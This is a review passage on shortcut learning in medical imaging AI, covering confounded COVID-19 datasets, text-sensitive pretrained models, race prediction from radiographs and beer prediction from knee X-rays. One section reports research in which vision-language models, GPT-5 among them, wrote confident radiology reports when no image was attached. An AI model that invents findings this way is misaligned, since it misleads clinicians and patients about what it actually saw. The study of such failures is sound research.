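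It is difficult to change a radiograph's projection and nothing else. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that shows how a patient's radiograph might have looked in the other view. Separate networks used to check the edited images identified the intended projection in 99.6% of cases and the patient's original sex in 94.8%, but matched the original label for pleural effusion in only 72.6%. The checking network also makes mistakes, so the edits may not have altered the effusion in all the other cases. Still, a disease classifier whose output changed after such an edit might be responding to an altered sign of disease rather than to the projection. Two real radiographs of the same patient, taken minutes apart in different positions, would make a cleaner comparison.

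### Better data instead of a different architecture

In the audit, performance depended heavily on the data and little on the network's architecture. Janizek told Physics World that researchers pay a lot of attention to new architectures, but that collecting better data made much more difference. This is expected under worst-case confounding, because any network flexible enough to recognise which dataset an image came from can use that to get the training answers right.

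Zhang and colleagues provide some independent support. They tested four COVID-19 collections for shortcuts in sharpness and contrast, using networks designed to detect only those cues. They found both in COVIDx, the collection used to train COVID-Net, and neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. One of the three was the Spanish BIMCV collection, so a dataset can pass this test and still contain other cues.

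*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* points out that more data is not necessarily better data. Thousands of extra images from the same two sources would leave the link between source and disease intact. The paper presents software that summarises a collection of images and picks out some for people to check before anyone trains a model on the collection.

DeGrave and Janizek recommend collecting images prospectively, which means planning the collection around the model's purpose instead of using existing images. They want each hospital to contribute a balanced set of positive and negative images. They also want clinicians to help design the study and identify likely confounders, and someone to audit the model before it goes to another hospital.

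The advice about balance matters because a classifier can still use the hospital as a cue when every hospital supplies both kinds of image but in different proportions, as in the three-hospital study. The data would at least include exceptions to that cue, so balancing or an adversary could help. DeGrave and Janizek do not think their recommendations would prevent shortcut learning entirely.

It is unclear how many patients such models affected. DeGrave thought they were rarely, if ever, used clinically. Driggs and the epidemiologist Laure Wynants said in MIT Technology Review that hospitals had used a few of the algorithms they reviewed, and Wynants feared these may have harmed patients. She could not find out how widely hospitals used them. Some hospitals had signed nondisclosure agreements with the companies that sold the software, and doctors sometimes told her they weren't allowed to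 say what they were using.

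## Printed text and missing images in large pretrained models

The classifiers in the University of Washington audit learned to use printed text because it helped predict COVID-19 in their training images. If developers build a classifier on a large network that another team trained for a different purpose, the classifier can also be sensitive to text before they train it on any diagnoses.

Teams with few labelled images often freeze a large pretrained network and train only a small prediction layer on its features, as Pedersen and colleagues did when they looked for a drain shortcut in MedCLIP. The prediction layer can use only the information in those features. If they respond strongly to printed letters and weakly to the lungs, it is easier to base a diagnosis on the letters, and every classifier built on the same network starts with this problem.

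### COVID-19 classification with PubMedCLIP

In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues looked for such a problem in PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained further on radiology images and their captions. CLIP is a pair of networks that OpenAI trained on pictures and captions from the internet. One network turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for a caption. Training makes the two lists more alike when the picture and caption belong together.

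PubMedCLIP learned to respond to text in images without needing disease labels. Kauffmann and colleagues suggest that doing so often helps match an image with the right caption.

To imitate the early pandemic, the team combined 2,597 NIH images with 535 from Cohen's repository (342 showing COVID-19 and 193 not). They trained a linear classifier on PubMedCLIP's features and tested it on 140 images of other patients. The table gives its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on positive images and its accuracy on negative images.

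| Test images | Balanced accuracy | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| All (70 positive, 70 negative) | 88.6% | 14% |
| Cohen's repository (70 positive, 25 negative) | 75.2% | 40% |
| NIH (45 negative) | 100% | 0% |

All the false positives came from Cohen's repository. The overall false positive rate of 14% therefore depends on how many easy NIH images are in the test set. In the training set, 94% of the negative images came from the NIH. With that proportion in the test set, the same classifier would have had a false positive rate of about 2.5% and a balanced accuracy of about 94%.

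A rule that labelled every image from Cohen's repository positive would have had a balanced accuracy of 82% on the 140 images. The classifier did somewhat better, so it was using more than the image source. The 40% rate is uncertain because it comes from only 25 images, with a 95% confidence interval of about 21% to 61%.

### Tracing the similarity of two radiographs to pairs of regions

These error rates show that the classifier handled the two sources differently, but not what in the images was responsible. Kauffmann and colleagues investigated this with BiLRP, a method that explains why a network represents two images as similar. If Φ(x) and Φ(x′) are the lists of features for two radiographs, their similarity is

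similarity = Σₖ Φₖ(x) × Φₖ(x′)

BiLRP extends an older method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts with one number that the network has computed and divides it among the units in the layer below, in proportion to how much each contributed. It repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the image. BiLRP does this for every feature in both images and combines the results:

BiLRP = Σₖ LRP(Φₖ(x)) ⊗ LRP(Φₖ(x′))

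The symbol ⊗ means multiplying each region's contribution in one image by each region's contribution in the other. Suppose there is only one feature, with a value of 3 in the first radiograph and 2 in the second, so the similarity is 3 × 2 = 6. LRP attributes 2.5 to printed text and 0.5 to the lungs in the first radiograph, and 1.6 to printed text and 0.4 to the lungs in the second. Pairing text with text then contributes 2.5 × 1.6 = 4 of the 6, and pairing lungs with lungs contributes 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The other 1.8 comes from pairing text in one image with lungs in the other.

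When the team applied BiLRP to pairs of COVID-19 images, the strongest links were between the text on one image and the text on the other. PubMedCLIP correctly rated the images as similar, but mainly because both contained text. BiLRP requires no disease labels or records of each image's source, so researchers can use it before they train a classifier.

The similarity matters for diagnosis because the linear classifier's score is a weighted sum of similarities to the training images:

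f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ × similarity(x, xᵢ) + θ

If the similarities depend on text, the score can too. The team's LRP maps showed that the classifier responded strongly to writing. In the NIH images, writing in the upper right corner counted as evidence against COVID-19. The negative images in Cohen's repository had different writing, and Kauffmann and colleagues think this is why the classifier so often labelled them positive.

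Another explanation is that many of those patients had other lung diseases, which can look like COVID-19. Even a classifier that used only the lungs might make more mistakes on their radiographs than on the NIH images. To tell these explanations apart, the team would have had to change the writing on the radiographs and run the classifier again, which they did not report doing.

They ran an experiment of this kind on photographs of trucks. When they added a logo to every photograph, the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%, while the accuracy of classifiers built on two networks pretrained without captions hardly changed. They then removed the parts of an early CLIP layer that responded most to text, and accuracy with the logo rose to 85.0%. This supports their view that training a network to match pictures to captions makes it sensitive to text, but they did not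 test the change on radiographs.

### An attention head that responds to corner text

Captions cannot be the only reason pretrained models respond to printed text. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) found a strong response to text in the corners of images in ViT-Base/16, a vision transformer pretrained to classify everyday photographs. The network cuts an image into 196 square patches and passes information between them through 144 units called attention heads. Each head gives every patch a weight, and patches with larger weights contribute more to what the head passes on.

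In the first radiograph that Muhumuza and Kalenzi examined, one attention head in the eighth layer put 34.6% of its weight on a single patch in the top left corner, which contained printed text. Equal weighting would have given each patch 0.5%, and no other head put more than 12.4% on any one patch.

The researchers then ran the network on 200 images from Cohen's repository. They counted the head as fixed on the corner if the average weight of the nine patches there was more than twice that of the 36 patches in the centre. The head met this criterion in 123 images (62%), and in 79% of 200 NIH images. Two other vision transformers had similar heads.

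The published averages for the 123 images imply that the corner received about 15% of the head's weight, compared with 4.6% if all patches had counted equally. Most of the weight went elsewhere in the image, though very little went to the centre. The researchers call the centre the lung region, but a square in the middle of a chest radiograph also contains much of the heart and spine.

To test whether the text drew the head's weight to the corner, they erased the text in two ways. Covering the corner with uniform grey did not work well, because the grey square stood out and drew weight itself. Inpainting, which fills an area with texture from its surroundings, reduced the weight on the corner in 158 of the 200 images. In the 123 images where the head had been fixed on the corner, the weight on the centre rose by an average factor of 1.52, while in the other 77 it hardly changed (0.99).

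This is good evidence that the head responded to something in the corner, but it does not show that the head recognizes text, since inpainting removes the contrast along with the letters. The researchers call the head both a "contrast detector" and an "annotation-reader". The first term is safer, because contrast in the corner also predicted which images would affect the head.

Training on radiographs did not remove the response. Muhumuza and Kalenzi fine-tuned every layer of the network on 200 images for 15 passes, and the head still focused on the corner in 121 of the original 123 images. The total rose from 123 to 125, too small an increase to support their suggestion that fine-tuning may strengthen the response. The training may have changed the network little because it used so few images and a low learning rate.

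### Whether the cue is redundant or unused

Muhumuza and Kalenzi next removed the head from a classifier that someone else had fine-tuned on CheXpert to recognise five categories, including pneumonia and a normal chest. The predicted category changed for 10 of the 200 images. This was no more common among images with the corner response (4.9%) than among the others (5.2%). In a second classifier, trained to detect pneumonia, removing the head changed one prediction.

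The researchers conclude that the network stores the text cue redundantly, so other heads supply the same information when one is missing. To test this, they removed three heads together from the CheXpert classifier. About 10% of the predictions changed, but images with the corner response were again affected no more than the rest (9.8% versus 11.7%). The researchers take this as confirmation that the cue is spread over still more parts of the network, and warn that the cue could cause failures at a hospital that labels its images differently.

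It is equally possible that the classifiers do not rely on the text. Removing the heads would then also have no specific effect, however many heads respond to the corner. The researchers say that removing three heads rules this out, but both explanations predict the result they got. The evidence that the other two heads carry the text cue is also weak. They were selected because their weights were concentrated on few patches, but neither gave any one patch more than about 9% of its weight.

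Erasing the text from the image itself can help distinguish the two explanations. This should change the diagnosis if the classifier uses the text by several routes, because it blocks all of them, but should have no effect if the classifier ignores the text. Muhumuza and Kalenzi had the inpainted images, but they report only how inpainting changed the head's weights, not its effect on diagnoses. The Washington team measured the classifier's output directly in its text swaps.

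Muhumuza and Kalenzi say the definitive experiment would compare a network fine-tuned on images with consistent text to one fine-tuned on the same number of images without text. The experiment would be most informative if the text predicted the diagnosis, because using it would then improve the first network's accuracy in training. If erasing the text changed that network's diagnoses but removing the heads did not, the network would be using the text, and its other components could carry the cue without those heads. Until someone runs this experiment, the simpler explanation is that these classifiers did not depend on the text, especially as neither was trained on Cohen's repository, where the test images came from.

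### Sorting a network's features into medical and spurious ones

Searching for one suspicious head requires some idea of what to look for. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried to find shortcuts without naming them in advance. Their team at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, used RAD-DINO, a network pretrained on chest radiographs.

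A single number inside a network often responds to several unrelated things. The team therefore trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites RAD-DINO's output as a combination of up to 64 features from a list of 12,288. Such features are often easier to name than the original numbers. The team kept the 120 that best separated images with a collapsed lung from the rest.

They then asked a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, to label what each feature highlighted and score it from 0 to 10 on how far it marked a spurious cue rather than evidence of a collapsed lung. Of the 120 features, 38 scored at least 8, including those for chest drains, heart monitor leads, the black strip at the edge of an image, and printed side markers with the words "portable" or "upright". When the team asked only about tubes, drains and lines, 24 features scored at least 8.

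To see whether the sorting was useful, the team trained a collapsed lung classifier on 1,152 radiographs in which the drain gave away the label. Half showed both a collapsed lung and a drain, and half showed neither. They used the high-scoring features to estimate the directions in RAD-DINO's output that corresponded to spurious cues, and added a penalty to the training loss:

loss = ordinary loss + λ × (sensitivity of the output to the spurious directions)²

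The classifier could still receive information about drains, but training penalized its use. The test set had four groups of 25 patients, one for each combination of collapsed lung (present or absent) and drain (present or absent). Accuracy in the worst group was 33.3% with ordinary training and 56.0% with training on balanced data. Several versions of the penalty matched or exceeded 56.0%.

This result is notable because Janizek and colleagues had good reason to think that technical remedies fail when a cue predicts the label perfectly. Here the language model provided the information missing from the labels, because it had already learned what drains look like.

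However, the method still used drain labels. The team used them to balance another 600 radiographs, from which they estimated the spurious directions, and chose the settings by accuracy on a validation set balanced in the same way. The improvement is also modest in absolute terms, since random guessing would be right about half the time in each group. With 25 patients in a group, one patient changes the group's accuracy by four percentage points.

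The language model scored how spurious each feature was by comparing it with the known signs of a collapsed lung. This is the more serious limitation for finding new biomarkers, because a real sign that nobody had named could get a high score, and the penalty would then tend to reduce the classifier's reliance on it.

*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) also searched a model's internal concepts, in a smaller experiment. When the model was asked to separate normal from abnormal CheXpert images, one of the concepts that mattered most was "wiring", which responded to pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads. These show that doctors already thought the patient was ill.

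### A top score on chest radiograph questions without any images

Many newer systems are vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and reply in words. The question is another possible source of shortcuts. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) showed how well a model can do from the questions alone on ReXVQA, a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest radiographs from four US health systems.

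A small language model with three billion parameters, which cannot process images, was trained on 100,000 of the benchmark's public questions and answers. On held-out questions, it did better than all the leading vision-language models in the comparison and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. It also wrote explanations of what the radiographs showed, some of them indistinguishable from the benchmark's own.

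The model must have been using patterns in the questions and answer options. Some findings are more common than others, wrong options can be implausible, and software-generated questions may have regularities that people do not notice. A random split into training and test questions preserves these patterns, just as it preserves the link between a hospital and a disease.

This differs from using an artifact such as a side marker, which is part of the patient's radiograph and may carry some information about how ill the patient is. The text-only model had no information about the patient beyond the wording of the question, so it could not distinguish a sick patient from a healthy one if the question and options were the same. Its high score therefore could not be evidence of an unknown sign of disease in the lungs. Cropping the images or adding hospitals would not fix the problem, because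 the fault lies in the benchmark.

Asadi and colleagues' small model was trained on ReXVQA's own training questions, which gave it an advantage over general models. The result does not show that vision-language models ignore images, and they do not claim that it does. But they also tested four leading models of late 2025 on six other benchmarks, including one on radiology. Without the images, the models kept on average 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy, partly through lucky guesses. On yes-or-no questions, for example, a model that is normally right 75% of the time would keep two-thirds of its accuracy by guessing at random.

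The models often did not mention that an image was missing. When asked to interpret a chest X-ray with no image attached, GPT-5 produced a report in the usual form, with findings and a conclusion. Asadi and colleagues call this a mirage. GPT-5.1 scored lower when they told it the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they left the image out without saying so. Checking a benchmark by asking models to guess can therefore underestimate how well they can answer the questions from the text alone.

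Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Mirage Probes* that mirages have two causes. A model may answer from patterns in the text alone, or it may form an internal representation of an image that does not exist. Rewriting a benchmark's questions would address only the first cause. Their evidence comes from probes that could distinguish mirage-like answers from others, and they leave direct tests of the two causes to future work.

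### Swapping the patient and covering the finding

Changing the image while keeping the question the same tests more directly whether a model uses the radiograph. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) did this with yes-or-no questions, most of which asked whether a finding was present. They replaced each radiograph with one from another patient whose label for that finding was either the same or the opposite. A perfect system would keep its correct answer when the label stayed the same and change it when the label was reversed.

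| System | Correct answers changed, same label | Correct answers changed, opposite label |
|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO with a prediction layer (no text) | 17.7% | 59.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6% | 15.0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% |

LLaVA-Med answered yes to every question. Mistral-Small changed its answers about as often when the label stayed the same as when it was reversed. The other four systems used the image, but they kept about half of their correct answers when a new radiograph made those answers wrong.

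Accuracy alone would have hidden much of this. A version of MedGemma that received only the question scored 55.3% overall, higher than Mistral-Small and LLaVA-Med. It scored 91.8% on a set of questions where the finding was always present, so answering yes every time would have scored 100%. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

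However, a system can pass the swap test by using a shortcut in the image, since a side marker or projection also changes with the patient. For the four systems that used the image, the gap between the two columns ranged from 22.7 to 41.8 percentage points. When Lotfinia and colleagues counted only questions where all the radiographs had the same projection, the gap ranged from 16.1 to 33.5 points. Some of the systems' apparent ability to detect disease may therefore have come from recognising the projection, although the smaller set of questions may also have been harder.

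Covering part of the image can show whether an answer depends on the right region. *SHOVIR* (Ruffini, Salmé and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that applies this test to models that write whole radiology reports, using MIMIC-CXR and PadChest images with boxes drawn around the findings. The researchers call it a direct shortcut when a model still reports a finding after they cover its box, and a contextual shortcut when covering one finding makes the model stop reporting another that is still visible.

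Neither result necessarily means the model has made a mistake. Some evidence of a disease may lie outside its box, and a covered area can become a cue, as Sourget and colleagues found with the optic disc. Radiologists also use one finding to interpret another. For example, fluid around the lungs can make heart failure a more likely explanation for a faint opacity.

Ruffini and colleagues tested eight models and found that shortcut use varied considerably between models and between the two collections. The models that scored highest on the usual measures of report quality were not necessarily those whose findings depended most on the correct part of the image.

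## Two predictions radiologists cannot make: race from chest images and beer drinking from knees

Two studies of predictions unrelated to pneumonia bear on the biomarker claims of 2020. Those claims rested on the assumption that if a network makes accurate predictions and doctors cannot tell how, it may have found an unknown sign in the body. In one study, networks identified patients' recorded race from chest radiographs almost perfectly. In the other, networks predicted from knee radiographs which patients avoided beer or refried beans. Radiologists can do neither, so both studies test what can be inferred when a network's accuracy exceeds human ability.

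### Recorded race in three American collections

Radiologists widely believed that it was almost impossible to identify a patient's race from a medical image. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) tested this belief on about 680,000 chest radiographs of 209,000 patients from MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and Emory University in Atlanta. The team used patients' self-reported race and defined race as a social, political and legal category rather than a biological one.

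They trained a ResNet-34 on each collection and tested it on all three. The table shows the AUCs for identifying Black patients.

| Training images | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | Emory |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.982 | 0.962 | 0.983 |
| CheXpert | 0.955 | 0.980 | 0.968 |
| Emory | 0.970 | 0.973 | 0.992 |

For Asian and White patients, the AUCs ranged from 0.914 to 0.988. The largest drop on external images was for Asian patients, from 0.986 to 0.914. By comparison, the COVID-19 network trained on images from Hannover and the NIH fell from 1.00 to 0.38 on unseen sources.

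Networks could also identify race from mammograms (AUC 0.81) and chest CT scans (AUC 0.96). The CT network still reached AUCs of 0.87 and 0.90 on scans from two other sources.

Gichoya and colleagues infer that the networks did not rely on local differences in how hospitals image patients of different races. The external tests make it very unlikely that the networks used a cue such as one hospital's side marker, but they are weaker evidence against cues that American hospitals share, such as the link between projection and illness. The team adds that everyone in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert was imaged in the same places by the same processes, "presumably independently of race", an assumption that later researchers have questioned.

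### Body size, disease and bone density

The team next tested whether a familiar trait, such as obesity, could explain how the networks identify race. If it did, a patient's body mass index alone should predict race fairly well, so they gave models this kind of information without the images.

| Information given to the model | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Body mass index | 0.55 |
| Disease labels, CheXpert | 0.57 |
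| Disease labels, MIMIC-CXR | 0.61 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.65 |

The networks given chest radiographs had AUCs above 0.95. They also did well when the team held a suspected factor roughly constant. Within groups of patients with similar body mass index, the AUCs were 0.92 to 0.99, and on images with no recorded disease they were 0.91 to 0.95. Restricting the training images to one hospital or one type of equipment made little difference.

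Bone density was another possible explanation, because earlier studies had found it to be higher on average in Black patients. Gichoya and colleagues clipped the brightest parts of the images, where dense bone appears, and the model still identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.96 on MIMIC-CXR. They acknowledge that some bone may have remained visible.

When the team trained a network on MIMIC-CXR images chosen so that diseases were equally common in each racial group, the AUC was only 0.75, which fits less well with the other results. The main text does not discuss this figure. Balancing the groups this way usually means discarding images, so a smaller training set could explain the drop, but networks could also rely on disease to predict race more than the other tests suggest.

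The tests also cover only recorded variables. Body mass index, for example, is a single number, while a radiograph shows shoulder width, ribcage shape and soft tissue thickness. Gichoya and colleagues accept that a combination of features could be partly responsible, but they could not identify one that explained the performance.

### Images that no longer look like radiographs

If the signal were in one area of the image or at one level of detail, removing that area or level of detail should remove the signal. The team filtered the MIMIC-CXR images to remove either fine detail or broad shapes. With a low-pass filter, which removes fine detail, performance fell substantially only once the images were badly blurred. With a high-pass filter, which removes broad shapes, networks still did well on images so degraded that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays.

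At resolutions of 160 × 160 pixels and above, the AUC exceeded 0.95, and even at 4 × 4 pixels it was better than chance. Adding noise lowered the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.80. In most cases, a network given one ninth of the image did almost as well as one given the whole image. Covering the regions that saliency maps marked as important lowered the AUC, but never below 0.67. Images with the lungs removed gave better results than images of the lungs alone, but whole images gave the best results.

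So the signal is spread widely across the image and is highly redundant. Dack and Dai found much the same for the signal that identifies an image's source, which survived when they shuffled the pixels. This similarity may point to exposure and processing, which affect every pixel, but a diffuse signal could also come from the amount of fat, muscle and bone that the X-rays pass through, which affects every pixel too.

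Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, removed all structure from 298,827 radiographs by counting only how many pixels had each shade of grey. From these counts, their best model distinguished Black patients from all others with a reported AUC of 0.77. The true AUC may be lower, because the paper may have swapped this model's AUC and accuracy. It lists an accuracy of 68.5%, while its other models trained on the full data had accuracies of 75% to 77% and AUCs of 0.68 to 0.70. Either way, the counts predict race better than chance but much less well than the whole image.

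### How much the imaging process contributes

William Lotter studied the imaging process directly in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024). According to Sutariya and Petersen's *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026), he found that technical factors such as the view contribute substantially to the recognition of race. This can happen without anyone intending to image patients differently. For example, a group that more often arrives through the emergency department will have more bedside images.

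However, view alone cannot account for the whole signal. By the formula used earlier for a rule with two scores, a cue with two values reaches an AUC of 0.97 only if its frequency differs by 94 percentage points between the groups. Almost all of one group's images would have to be AP, and almost none of the other's.

Burns and colleagues restricted the images to one model of X-ray machine, one tube voltage and a narrow range of exposures. A network that saw the full images still identified race with an AUC of 0.99, the same as without these restrictions. This is good evidence that differences in voltage, exposure and machine model are not essential to the prediction. Positioning and cropping could still have differed between racial groups.

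Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) draw a broader conclusion in *RadDiff*, that non-biological confounders largely drive the prediction of race. Their system uses vision and language models to describe how two sets of radiographs differ. They trained a network to recognise race, selected the images it classified as White or Asian with over 95% confidence, and compared the two sets. Several differences concerned medical devices, such as where implanted ports and breathing tubes ended. Seven of the top ten descriptions for the Asian set emphasised normal findings.

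That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. Two sets of images can differ in ways the network didn't use, and nobody altered the devices to see whether the prediction changed. The network was right only about 75% of the time, so it may have missed most of what Gichoya and colleagues' networks detected. The system is also poorly suited to finding a faint texture that no radiologist has described, because it can report only differences that have names, and its top description scored 47% on a benchmark with known answers.

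Studies of the heart give some support to the idea that context matters. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks could predict age and sex from heart ultrasound videos at more than one institution, but their predictions of race were less accurate and transferred poorly. The study's experiments suggested that known confounders contributed to the race predictions. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* (2024) found that networks identified race very accurately from whole heart MRI images but much less accurately from images cropped tightly around the heart. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues showed in *Bias in vital signs?* (2025) that models can also learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

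The model that combined age, sex, disease and body build ranked about 35 in every 100 pairs of patients wrongly, while the networks given the images ranked fewer than five wrongly. Holding the X-ray machine and its settings constant did not close that gap. The comparison is rough, because none of these studies divides the chest radiograph signal into explained and unexplained shares, and AUCs cannot be added or subtracted to calculate them. Lotter's work identifies real contributors to the networks' ability, but most of that ability still has no agreed explanation, either in anatomy or in the way hospitals take X-rays.

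### Whether disease classifiers use the race signal

Gichoya and colleagues say that models appear to use their ability to recognise race in ways that produce different health outcomes. Their experiments do not show this, because they trained networks to predict race and did not examine diagnoses. In a test by Glocker and colleagues, training a network to detect disease barely increased the information about race that could be recovered from it.

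Sutariya and Petersen trained a DenseNet-121 to detect disease on MIMIC-CXR and then froze it. A new layer added to the frozen network predicted race with an AUC of only 0.64 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.62 on CheXpert. Cropping the images to a rectangle around the lungs reduced the CheXpert figure to 0.59 and left the diagnostic AUC almost unchanged (0.738 instead of 0.742). They recommend cropping to reduce racial shortcuts, but on MIMIC-CXR it did not reduce them, and the average difference in diagnostic AUC between racial groups grew slightly, from 0.033 to 0.035.

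*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison, with 117 chest radiograph classifiers tested at two hospitals. No classifier's AUC differed significantly between racial groups at either hospital. But at one hospital, 107 of the 117 classifiers wrongly flagged healthy images at significantly different rates between racial groups, with a median difference of 12 per 100 images. At the other hospital, 54 did, with a median difference of 6. The classifiers ranked patients about equally well within each group but gave one group higher scores overall.

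The same pattern appeared with image features from a network with random weights, so it does not depend on a network having learned to encode race. Differences in age, illness or projection could also shift the scores. Lotfinia and colleagues report that Lotter reduced a racial difference in missed diagnoses by choosing a separate threshold for each view, which is consistent with projection affecting the scores.

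### Beer, refried beans and 25,000 knees

In a study published in *Scientific Reports* in December 2024, Hill, Koback and Schilling trained ResNet-18 networks to predict from a knee X-ray whether a person avoided refried beans or beer. They chose predictions that nobody would mistake for a discovery. Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer* reports that they used over 25,000 X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, an NIH-funded research archive. The labels came from the participants' answers to diet surveys.

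The AUC was 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer, according to Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*. Both scores are modest, but the one for beer is higher than the 0.70 that the COVID-19 classifier in Minnesota reached in daily use.

An earlier paper from the same group, *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (Koback, Hill and colleagues, 2024), suggests how this could work. It found that a ResNet-18 could identify with over 95% accuracy which clinical centre had taken an X-ray in this archive. The centres also differed in their patients and outcomes. If eating habits also differ between cities, recognising the centre helps to predict them.

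The formula for a rule with two scores shows how large the difference would have to be. An AUC of 0.63 requires

TPR − FPR = 2 × 0.63 − 1 = 0.26

A single centre could therefore produce the whole result for beans if it supplied, for example, 50% of the people who avoided them and 24% of the people who ate them. For beer, the two shares would have to differ by 46 percentage points. Several weaker cues could also combine to produce these results. The researchers found that networks could recognise not only the centre but also the patient's sex and race, the manufacturer of the X-ray machine and the year of the image.

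Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* describes attempts to remove the cues one at a time as only marginally successful. Hill explains there that when the team prevented a network from learning one cue, the network learned another that it had previously ignored. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* calls the networks' saliency maps spurious. A saliency map will mark some part of the knee whether or not the knee contains any information about beans.

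NHPR's *Dartmouth study shows AI could be ‘double-edged sword’ in medical research* (2024) reports that the networks used variables such as race, sex and city to make their predictions. But in a passage that Health Imaging quotes, the researchers say that a network's ability to learn such a variable shows only that a shortcut is possible, not that a network trained for another task uses it. So they showed that many cues were available, but did not fully explain the 0.63 and 0.73.

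They are nevertheless confident that the networks found nothing in the knees themselves that reveals what a person eats or drinks. They conclude more broadly that deep learning is better suited to prediction than to testing hypotheses, and that claiming a discovery requires far more than showing that a network found a correlation in the images.

### What implausibility can and cannot rule out

The race signal transferred to other hospitals, and after years of work there is still no agreed description of it. The dietary signal was weaker, and the researchers had reason to suspect an artifact before they trained a model. They could treat any score above 0.5 as a sign that the model was detecting something other than whether patients ate beans.

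But the implausibility of a prediction does not reliably show that it depends on quirks of one hospital's images. Most radiologists would have called the prediction of race implausible too, and it did not depend on such quirks. The dietary predictions may not depend entirely on artifacts either. Men's knees are larger on average than women's, so if men in the archive drank more beer, a network could predict beer drinking partly from bone size. That shortcut would come from the patient's body and could hold up at other hospitals, so an external test might make the beer classifier look better than it is.

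Shortcuts are easier to miss when a prediction is plausible, because nobody is looking for them. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research* describes a network trained on 25,049 observations from 2,877 people in the same archive to predict how much knee pain they felt. Unlike beer drinking, knee pain could well have a visible cause that the usual grading of arthritis misses, which is a good reason to take the result seriously. But a network can recognise the centre just as easily when it is trained to predict pain as when it is trained to predict bean consumption, and outcomes differed between centres. The pain network therefore needs the same checks as the beer classifier, although none of this shows that it used a shortcut.

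It is reasonable to give a plausible claim better odds at the outset. The mistake is to count a high score as further support when a shortcut would have produced the same score. In the odds form of Bayes' rule,

odds of a real sign after the result = odds before × P(result if there is a real sign) / P(result if there is none)

With the COVID-19 datasets of 2020, a network could score close to 100% whether or not the disease left an unknown mark on the lungs. Such a score was almost equally probable in both cases, so the likelihood ratio was about 1. Someone who thought beforehand that a new sign was as likely as not should have thought the same afterwards, and someone who gave the bean hypothesis one chance in a million should have kept that estimate too. The accuracy was almost no evidence for either hypothesis, but only the bean result looks absurd enough for a reader to notice.

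Medically plausible labels are also more exposed to shortcuts than absurd ones. The networks predicted beer drinking from knee X-rays with an AUC of 0.73, even though hospitals do not send beer drinkers to a different X-ray machine. But suspected COVID-19 often changed where and how staff took the X-ray.

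## How to tell an artifact from a sign of disease that nobody has named

The suggestion that COVID-19 classifiers had found new biomarkers rested on a short argument:

1. The model is accurate on images it has not seen before.
2. No known radiographic sign explains its accuracy.
3. So the model has found a new sign of the disease.

### Where the argument breaks

The first premise establishes only that something in the images predicts the label. The conclusion follows only if nothing except the disease's effect on the body could have predicted the label. This assumption is false when each label's images come from a different source, as in the COVID-19 datasets of 2020, because a classifier can then predict the label by recognising the source.

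The second premise is also harder to establish than it looks, because it requires measuring how well the known signs predict the disease, including faint signs and combinations of signs. A network may simply detect these better than radiologists do.

A new sign could exist even though the argument for it fails. A network that recognises the source of an image may also have learned a real sign of the disease. If its score drops to chance once the source cues are removed, the lungs could still contain a sign that the network never learned.

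Duede (2022) argues in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* that a network nobody understands can guide researchers to a hypothesis, as long as they then justify the hypothesis by other means. In his example, mathematicians suspected that the geometric and algebraic properties of knots were connected, so they trained a network to predict an algebraic quantity called the signature from geometric measurements. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They then found that three of the measurements accounted for most of this accuracy, and used them to formulate a conjecture. The network's accuracy plays no part in justifying that conjecture.

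A COVID-19 classifier could guide research in the same way, but its accuracy is weaker evidence of a new connection, because a radiograph depends on the machine, the staff and the software as well as the patient, while a knot's measurements depend only on the knot. An accuracy of 78% on knots is therefore a better reason to look for a new connection than 99% on the COVID-19 datasets of 2020.

### What each test can rule out

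Researchers have used seven main kinds of test on chest radiograph classifiers. The table gives one result from each kind and the errors each kind is prone to.

| Test | Example | What it can rule out | How a real sign can look like an artifact | How an artifact can look like a real sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the source | Zech and colleagues: 99.95% of NIH images identified | A source cue, if even a capable network cannot recognise the source | The source is recognisable in nearly every collection, so the test casts doubt on sound classifiers too | Cues that vary within a source, such as a ward's machine, go unnoticed |
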